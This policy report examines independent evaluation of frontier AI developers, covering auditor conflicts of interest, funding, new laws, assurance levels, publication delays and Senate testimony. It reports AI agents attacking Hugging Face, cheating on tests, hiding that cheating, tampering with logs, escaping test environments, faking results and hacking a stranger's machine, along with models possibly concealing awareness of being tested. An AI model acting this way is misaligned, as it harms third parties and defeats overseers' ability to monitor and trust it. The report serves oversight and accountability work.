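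Tech Policy Press cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron, as an example of how financial dependence can bias an assessor. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Congress later barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding about Anthropic, but Accenture's evaluation work is too new to have much of a record. Outsiders would struggle to detect a softened report from inside a developer, so the case for separating the two jobs doesn't depend on finding one.

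Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. It said it was funding Accenture because the work was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

### The FrontierMath dispute

An evaluator's undisclosed tie to a company can damage trust even if it never changes a result. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems. Most of the problems were unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while no earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

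Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. After one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

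OpenAI's access to the answers was probably a bigger problem than its money. A company that has a test's answers could train on them or, less blatantly, try several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best score. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had misused the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since updated the problem set. But readers in December couldn't weigh these possibilities because they didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

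Epoch responded by publishing an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and by arranging to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It now also publishes *Funders*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The list includes $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has given Epoch far larger sums for general support. Because the list covers donations, it may not include what a company pays to commission a benchmark. A reader checking a particular test should also look for a statement about that test.

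### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required these plants to have pollution audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to be certified by the state.

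The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest as they were. Each plant in the new system received a randomly chosen auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles released from chimneys), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 28% compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

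State certification had not made the old audits honest, so a register of approved AI auditors may not be enough either. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show which mattered most. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool might therefore achieve much less if nobody checks their work.

Those checks would also be harder to do. Someone can find out whether an auditor lied about a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but no instrument can measure whether a model would sabotage safety research. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same transcripts. A second team could still rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, regrade some of the transcripts, or check that the report includes every result, though this would catch false reporting better than poor judgement.

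Random assignment requires roughly interchangeable auditors, but AI evaluators specialise. It would make no sense, for example, to assign SecureBio to investigate deceptive reasoning. A lottery could work within a speciality once several organisations are competent in it. Until then, an independent body could choose the evaluator. Either way, an evaluator could no longer win its next job by pleasing the company it had just examined.

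### Donors, pools, governments and insurers

Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse developers' money, as METR does. It also lets researchers pursue questions that no company would fund. But donors can lose interest, and they decide which organisations and risks receive attention. Donations also don't give an evaluator a right of access to a company. METR's $71 million means it doesn't need fees from Anthropic, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models.

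In a July 2025 article, Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would organise the first contributions from its founding members. Pooling would weaken the link between one company's fees and one evaluator's findings. But if the companies ran the fund, they could still favour evaluators who are lenient with all of them. A fund that the companies can't control, with contributions required by law, would be much stronger. In the United States, listed companies already pay a compulsory levy to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit them.

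Governments could appoint evaluators or do the testing themselves. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June directing the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Unlike a philanthropist, a government can compel a company to cooperate if the law allows it. But it can also have its own interests, such as winning a technological race or protecting a company that supplies its armed forces, and a change of administration can end a testing programme. Public money therefore works best when the people doing the tests have some legal protection.

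Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, wants governments to license private groups, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the big developers for revenue would have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff". Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, so licensing alone is not enough to address this. The government must also check the verifiers' work and withdraw licences from bad ones.

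Insurance creates a different incentive, because an insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage. It can refuse cover or charge more until a developer fixes a problem. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether existing policies cover AI risks, and to require explicit cover when they buy from frontier AI companies. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion and an AI system causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to study the rest. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there are none for the catastrophes that most concern evaluators. Insurance would probably do more to reduce ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files.

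These remedies solve different problems, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, a compulsory levy could fund the evaluations, a public body could choose the evaluators, and a separate team could check a sample of their results. That would be closer to the Gujarat system than anything now in force for AI.

### What the law requires

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
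| EU Code of Practice | In force; signing is voluntary | Outside evaluation of the most serious risks, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start 1 January 2028 | Independent compliance audits of large developers, with published summaries |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A framework for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors |
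| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | Independent verification organisations at national level |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, while Tech Policy Press says the Code of Practice requires independent assessment in some cases. Developers that sign the Code commit to using qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable existing one or they have searched and failed to find anyone qualified. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

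The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one could become important because there are so few evaluators. A developer that starts looking early and offers reasonable terms may still find that every qualified group is busy. A developer that offers bad terms could also fail to find one, so the EU's AI Office should ask what terms the evaluators turned down. The office gained power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

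Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must commission the audits themselves, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Compulsory audits are still better than voluntary ones, because a company can't stop inviting outsiders. But if developers can choose freely among auditors, lenient auditors may get most of the work. Passing a compliance audit also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer can follow every applicable rule and still build a dangerous one.

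The two California laws deal with the supply of verifiers. CNBC describes them as creating a framework for IVOs and a registry of auditors, which is different from requiring developers to hire one. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. Company support doesn't make a law weak, but a company has less reason to oppose a law that creates verifiers than one that requires it to use them.

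Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI says it supports the part about IVOs. The bill had not become law when CNBC reported on it in October. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill's main value is to create a market for verification, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to jobs outside the AI companies. That would ease the shortage of evaluators, but it won't make them more independent if the developers are the only customers and can choose whom to hire.

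The one-page White House accord commits its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, to outside review and to monitoring what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions. Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work. A company could hire a firm it does other business with, give it a narrow task, keep most of the report private, and still plausibly claim to have complied.

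### Four levels of assurance

Laws and pledges that call for an "independent audit" do not specify how much confidence the audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. At higher levels, auditors accept less of the company's information without checking it and examine more of the organisation.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on company statements, and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

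AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and neither is yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack were far from that standard, since they had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. An auditor at AAL-4 would need to verify such a claim independently, which is partly a technical problem. Brundage and colleagues want developers and philanthropists to fund research into ways of doing this.

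The levels make it harder to present a limited review as a thorough one. If a company says that auditors have approved its safeguards, a reader can ask whether the auditors checked one product at AAL-1 or the whole company at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. An audit of a monitoring system would expire, for example, if the company gave its agents a new tool that the system couldn't monitor.

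A high level doesn't guarantee a good auditor, so the proposal treats independence separately. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between auditing and industry would face a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

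Some of the people behind the proposal have an interest in its success. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, and some of these organisations could win work if governments required audits. The lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly ran policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing and endorsed the Illinois bill. The proposal discloses the contributors' employers on its first page.

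## How long independent findings take to appear

If an audit's conclusion lapses when a company changes its models, readers need to see it before the change for it to be useful. Some outside findings appear on launch day, while others appear only after the developer has trained newer models. The table below gives the delay for nine findings. METR's dates come from its lists of publications, including *Featured Research*. The release date of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a vendor's blog post, Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026). The date of Anthropic's August report comes from ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026).

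| Starting point | Independent finding | Days between | Examples of newer models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR's evaluation, 26 June | −13 | – |
| Release of Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR's evaluation, 22 September | 0 | – |
| Launch of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | ARC Prize Foundation's scores, 3 September | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's statement that its agents attacked Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | Outside investigation, 26 August | 36 | Claude Opus 5 |
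| End of the period covered by the Frontier Risk Report, 16 March 2026 | METR's report, 19 May | 64 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's risk report, 14 August 2026 | METR's review of the misalignment section, 20 October | 67 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic's risk report, 24 February 2026 | METR's review of the section on automated research, 8 May | 73 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's risk report, 14 August 2026 | METR's review of the section on automated research, 5 November | 83 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder |
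| Last sessions of the biology trial, summer 2025 | Hong and colleagues' results, 2026 | More than 90 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

The delay depends mostly on the method. An evaluator who gets a model before launch can finish by launch day, but a reviewer of a risk report can't start until the company has written at least a draft. A laboratory trial needs participants, weeks of sessions and then analysis. Peer review can add several more months, so researchers often post their results first.

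How soon an evaluation appears depends on how long before launch the evaluator gets access, and a company's cooperation doesn't guarantee a quick result. METR, working without DeepSeek, published an evaluation of the company's R1 model 44 days after its release on 20 January 2025. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a partnership with the developer, but that evaluation still came out 39 days after the model's release on 24 February 2025.

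### The ARC Prize scores for GPT-6 Astra

On launch day, the ARC Prize Foundation qualified OpenAI's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra by publishing two results. Astra scored 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context during a long task, and 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, which the foundation uses to compare models. About 37 percentage points of the higher score therefore depended on the software around the model.

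OpenAI announced o3's score on the maths benchmark FrontierMath in December 2024. Outsiders had only the company's number for about four months, until Epoch AI tested the released model. Epoch's score was much lower, but the model had changed since the announcement, so the result could not establish how accurate OpenAI's score had been.

Evaluators can test a model quickly on ARC-AGI-3 because the tasks already exist and the scoring follows fixed rules. There are no ready-made tasks or fixed scoring rules for testing a claim that a model won't sabotage its developer's research, so a same-day finding about it will usually be much less conclusive.

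### How much time testers get

In April 2025, METR complained that it had relatively little time to evaluate o3. It had tested the model only with simple agent software, and expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance. In a survey that year, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI for the longest continuous access it had given any outside tester before release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three", which means between 10 and 15 business days. According to the standard SecureBio follows, testers often need at least 20.

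The figure is also a best case, since the survey covered only the tester with the longest access. OpenAI capped testers' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers. A cap can reduce how much testing fits into a two-week window, because agent tests need many queries.

Other companies' answers are less informative. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, reported allowing more than three weeks of testing with no limit on queries. But it wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so it isn't clear that anyone had used that time. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

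The time testers reported having in 2026 varied. SecureBio had only four business days with Astra, a fifth of the recommended minimum. METR did not complain about time in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, where cheating was the main obstacle. For work on companies' internal monitoring, METR had one person at Anthropic in the spring and later one at OpenAI, alongside a colleague from Redwood Research, for three weeks each. These examples are too few and too different to show whether testing windows have become longer or shorter since o3.

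A short test can also raise a question that nobody has time to answer. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found the model far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. It may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so. The second possibility would undermine METR's reassurance, and telling the two apart probably requires access to the model's internal states as well as more time.

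### Why METR's May review did not cover Mythos Preview

METR states in a footnote to its 8 May review that the review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February report had made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 can't automate AI research, a weaker model can't either. That argument doesn't extend to a stronger model, and the central evidence was a survey about Opus 4.6.

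Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, while METR was still working on its review. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic at first gave the model only to cybersecurity firms, because it could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that the company published changes to the risk report at the same time. By the time METR's review appeared, a more capable model was already in use outside Anthropic. The review was still accurate, but a reader who missed the footnote could easily have thought that "very low" risk applied to Anthropic's best model.

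The dates in METR's account of the process show where the 73 days went.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before METR received the private material | 24 February to 6 March | 10 |
| Preparing a list of disagreements | 6 to 25 March | 19 |
| Writing a draft | 25 March to 14 April | 20 |
| Revising it after sharing it with Anthropic | 14 to 27 April | 13 |
| From final versions to publication | 27 April to 8 May | 11 |

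Even if METR had received the material on the first day and published as soon as it finished, the review would have taken 52 days and missed Mythos Preview. More reviewers might have shortened the middle stages, though Anthropic's staff also had to answer their questions.

The company's own report can be out of date before a review begins. Anthropic's August report covered the situation up to 15 July but was published on 14 August, after the company had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. METR's two reviews of that report came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July. By then, rival companies had also released new models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the same week of October.

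A long study can still use recent evidence. METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, and METR could use data from new models as they appeared. This more current data is why METR's estimate of the speedup in benchmark progress, 1.9 times, was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published in its system card for Haiku 5.5.

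### Other causes of delay

Outsiders can't investigate an incident that nobody has discovered. Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't disclose this until September, when it also announced METR's inquiry (SC Media). A company that routinely searched its test records could have shortened this delay of about eight months, but METR could not have done so by working faster.

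Negotiation takes less time when the company is under pressure. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and reached an agreement with the investigators nine days later. The wider programmes for embedded evaluators took longer to set up. Anthropic announced its terms 33 days after its chief executive's promise in September, and OpenAI took 65 days. Standard contracts would help shorten negotiations, because much of the discussion concerns confidentiality and publication rights, which come up every time.

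Redaction seems to remove information without delaying publication much. METR's study of AI's contribution to Anthropic's research ran to about 100 pages before the company cut it heavily, according to Mowshowitz, yet the public version appeared a week after the assessment ended. The May review had no redactions and took 11 days to go from final text to publication. The comparison is rough because some of the work on the longer report may have overlapped with the assessment.

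METR needed four developers to clear their non-public information before it could finish the Frontier Risk Report. The report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended.

The effect of staff numbers is harder to measure. Between March and November 2026, METR published eleven evaluations, reviews and investigations of companies and their models, including its joint work with Redwood Research. It was also investigating Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Its October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's report, yet it appeared 67 days after that report became public. The work probably didn't take that long, so some of the delay may have been because staff were busy with other projects, though METR has not said so.

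Some work needs a long time. During the November study, METR changed its view several times about what might hold back further progress, as it received more detailed data and interviewed about 15 staff. If it had published after three weeks, it might have reported a view it later dropped. Extra visits also changed what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack concluded about concealment. In the biology trial, even fewer people would have been able to finish the tasks if the laboratory sessions had been shorter.

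When a company publishes its report and an outside review on the same day, readers may not notice that the findings were delayed. Anthropic released its pilot sabotage report (Bowman et al.) together with METR's review on 28 October 2025, so readers never saw the company's argument without the criticism. But the report described models in use that summer. Holding back a report until its review is ready helps readers judge the argument, but it leaves them with neither document in the meantime.

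### When a late finding still matters

A finding published after a model's launch can't affect that launch, but it may still be useful, depending partly on what it shows. A finding that a model can do something dangerous stays true of that model and probably applies to its successors, while a finding that a model can't do something may stop being useful as soon as a better model appears. Reassuring findings about ability therefore need more frequent updates than alarming ones. Two such reassuring findings are the biology trial's result for novices using mid-2025 models and METR's conclusion that agents in February and March could not make a rogue deployment robust.

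Findings about methods stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. A survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" will be just as uninformative about the next model. METR's objection to that survey came too late for the release of Opus 4.6 but in time for Anthropic to write better questions. Findings about weaknesses in a company's monitoring also stay useful unless the company has replaced the system.

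Old findings also matter when companies base new arguments on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but if the Fable 5 assessment had missed something, the argument for Opus 5 would be weaker too. An outsider who found the mistake months later would have found a problem with both models, including the one on sale.

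A finding that comes too late for one decision can still inform a later one. METR's findings of 5 November came too late to affect how Anthropic trained the models METR studied, but Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors could read the findings before buying. Waiting can also improve the evidence, as months of public use did for METR's May review of Opus 4.6. But a company has to release a model to get that kind of evidence, so it's a poor substitute for testing before release when a mistake could be catastrophic.

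### Periodic and release-based reviews

METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to assess companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they had released. It argues that the whole industry should adopt such assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. The case for this is strong because a model can be dangerous before its public release, or without one. Mythos Preview was used outside Anthropic but was not open to the public. In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A review triggered by a public launch would have missed all three models or come too late.

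Many important questions are also about the company as a whole. METR's recommendations for assessing loss of control cover what can be learned from a developer's incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research. The answers depend on monitoring, staff and computing systems that several models share. Reviewing these once for all the models saves work, and doing so on a fixed schedule means evaluators don't have to rush before a launch.

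Even on a regular schedule, the published evidence ages between reviews. If a review appears L days after the period it covers, and a new one appears every T days, the latest published evidence is between L and L + T days old, with an average of L + T/2. With the Frontier Risk Report's lag of 64 days and a review every six months (182 days), readers would rely on evidence between 64 and 246 days old, with an average of 155. Doubling the frequency would cut the average to about 110 days, while halving the lag would cut it only to 123. More frequent reviews would help more than faster writing, although they need more staff.

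Evidence that is 246 days old, about eight months, could be badly out of date. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by 30 countries, began publishing updates between its annual editions. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

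According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months and says the company will work towards comprehensive outside review. If the reports came every three months, outside reviews as slow as those of the August report would appear shortly before the next report was due. Reviewers would do better to check the main changes each quarter and the full argument once or twice a year. California already expects large developers to summarise their assessments of internal use every three months by default, so the companies should have much of the material ready.

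The best argument for keeping release-based tests is that they give evaluators leverage. A developer about to launch a model has a reason to fix problems quickly and can still delay the release, whereas a finding in a scheduled report creates less urgency. Customers also need to know about the particular model they are about to use, and a regular schedule lets a company make a risky change just after the reviewers leave.

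The two approaches work best together. Evaluators can run short tests of abilities and safeguards before each launch and examine the company's monitoring and internal use on a schedule. A company should also have to notify its reviewers when it finishes training a model clearly more capable than any they have reviewed, or gives its agents access to important new systems. Under such a rule, reviewers would have started reviewing Mythos Preview before the cybersecurity firms received it.

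## Expert testimony and advice to lawmakers

Some lawmakers act on outside findings within days of publication. On 3 September 2026, eight days after METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face attack, five legislators behind AI laws in New York, Illinois and California urged companies to slow down. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited recent reports of agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking companies. But most lawmakers will never read a long technical report, so what they learn depends on who explains it to them and in what setting.

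### Routes to lawmakers

Experts advise lawmakers most visibly at hearings, where a witness submits a written statement, gives a short talk and answers questions. They can also send written evidence without appearing. METR has commented on US government plans since 2023, including in its *AI Action Plan comment* to the White House in March 2025. Industry groups also submit written comments. The US Senate record of a September 2025 hearing with Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, includes submissions from two technology trade associations.

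Other routes are less formal. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable where members shared their own worries about AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Governments can also commission a report from a panel of experts.

Closed briefings let experts discuss sensitive matters, but nobody outside the room can check what they said. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They also think the secrecy helped stall later AI bills, but that is harder to show, since public hearings often end without legislation too.

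Companies can usually reach lawmakers before outsiders have evidence to offer. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI employees after the company disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Within days, House members proposed one bill to let officials shut down dangerous models and another to require independent security audits. The outside investigators published their findings five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

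### Who chooses the witnesses

In Congress, a committee's chair controls most invitations to testify. The minority party can usually invite at least one witness but may still not get the people it wants. At a June 2026 hearing on AI security, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) thanked the private-sector and civil-society witnesses but asked for federal officials at a future hearing.

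Nobody seems to have published a full count of industry and independent witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. The table lists six hearings as examples.

| Hearing | From AI developers or their industry body | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2023 | Anthropic | Two professors |
| Senate, September 2024 | None | Four, including former OpenAI and Google staff |
| Senate, May 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | AMD and CoreWeave, which supply chips and computing power |
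| House, December 2025 | Anthropic and Google | Two others |
| House, June 2026 | Google and the Frontier Model Forum | Others including a security start-up's chief executive and a policy analyst |
| Senate, September 2026 | None | METR, Apollo Research, the AI Futures Project, a law professor and a security company |

The mix of witnesses at these hearings varied with the subject, but the hearings are not a random sample, so they can't show the overall balance. The U.S. Senate record of the May 2025 hearing on American competitiveness lists only company executives. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a more mixed panel. No frontier developer testified at the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, although the chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, had invited Sam Altman.

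A count of witnesses would also not show which of them had inside knowledge of AI companies. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a witness from Georgetown University disclosed that she had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the September 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced all four witnesses as people who had helped develop AI at Meta, Google or OpenAI.

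Sometimes the company is the best available witness. The December 2025 hearing concerned a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for largely autonomous spying on about 30 targets, as Lee describes in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Lawmakers had good reason to question Anthropic's staff because the company had discovered the campaign, but they had nobody with equal knowledge who could contradict the staff's account.

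Hearings leave little time for technical detail. Witnesses before Congress typically speak for about five minutes, then share question time with the rest of the panel. Written questions are probably better for establishing facts, because staff can draft them carefully and a company can look up the answers. Hawley held his hearing on 30 September. He had sent OpenAI 16 written questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due the next day, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

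### Chris Painter's statement to the Senate

Chris Painter, METR's president, told the subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (written statement). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) report his main points. The table compares those points with the evidence METR had published or gathered.

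| Painter's point | Main evidence available to METR | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack | Transcripts from OpenAI, mostly read by AI agents | OpenAI and the investigators |
| Agents spent days trying to hide their cheating | The same transcripts | OpenAI and the investigators |
| Agents can complete tasks that take experts days | METR's tests of models | Anyone with similar tasks and access to the models |
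| People often can't supervise agents in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI | METR's work inside several companies | The companies and the evaluators they admit |
| Government and companies should publish more | A judgement about policy | Anyone |

Painter could make the first two points only because OpenAI had let outsiders read its agents' transcripts. The victim, Hugging Face, provided some support by reconstructing about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Those records confirm that the attack was large, but they can't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

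Painter's account of the agents' purpose was the most contestable part of his testimony. He called the attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", meaning the agents' effort to get away with cheating. OpenAI's report had emphasised a different motive, so senators who heard only Painter's account could easily have mistaken a disputed interpretation for settled fact.

OpenAI's absence made this worse. Painter also described attempts to interfere with logs, while the company's report was more reassuring on that point. If OpenAI had been there too, a senator could have asked both of them which logs they meant.

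Details can also change as people repeat them. Liu reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, but the company launched tens of thousands from 7 July. Painter may have been counting only part of the test. Two weeks later, according to Keith's *Panel* (2026), a think-tank researcher at a Congressional Internet Caucus event described the whole incident as part of a training run. But the attack came from a test of the models' hacking ability.

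METR stood to gain from greater openness, since it needs companies' permission for much of its work. But Painter asked for information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents to be made public, which would help METR's critics and competitors as much as METR.

His recommendation is well supported because nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. METR had documented 44 cases by July in which agents defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results (The Decoder). To turn that count into a rate, lawmakers would need to know how many times agents ran and how thoroughly each company searched its records. Without that information, a rule that only required companies to report incidents could make the company that searched most thoroughly look the most dangerous.

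Openness alone may not be enough. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. It could work with outside groups such as METR.

Several senators backed Painter's call for more incident reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for designing agents recklessly, and he had outlined his bill in a newspaper the day before, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The testimony therefore can't have been the source of the bill, but it gave him a detailed example to support it.

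Hawley knew about the outside investigation before the hearing. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that he complained in a September letter to Altman that the public knew only what OpenAI had disclosed to its "partner auditors" and allowed them to investigate. Because METR had been open about the restrictions on its work, Hawley had grounds to ask for more.

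### The other Senate witnesses

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, used the limits on METR's access as evidence (Kokotajlo, 2026). He compared the investigation to visiting Jurassic Park after a worker's death and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. The comparison is fair about the scope, because OpenAI had excluded other incidents. His complaint that METR got only six days on site is less fair, because the investigators had planned on two days and OpenAI invited them back.

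Kokotajlo can criticise OpenAI freely because he doesn't need its permission to do his work, but his evidence is less current. In a personal forecast, he gave a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He also proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. The figure of about half comes from outside estimates, and lawmakers would need the companies' records to confirm it or enforce a limit.

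A senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret. He replied, "Minus 12 months," and explained that one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. His answer could mislead, because some models' reasoning was still readable. The Hugging Face investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought that summer.

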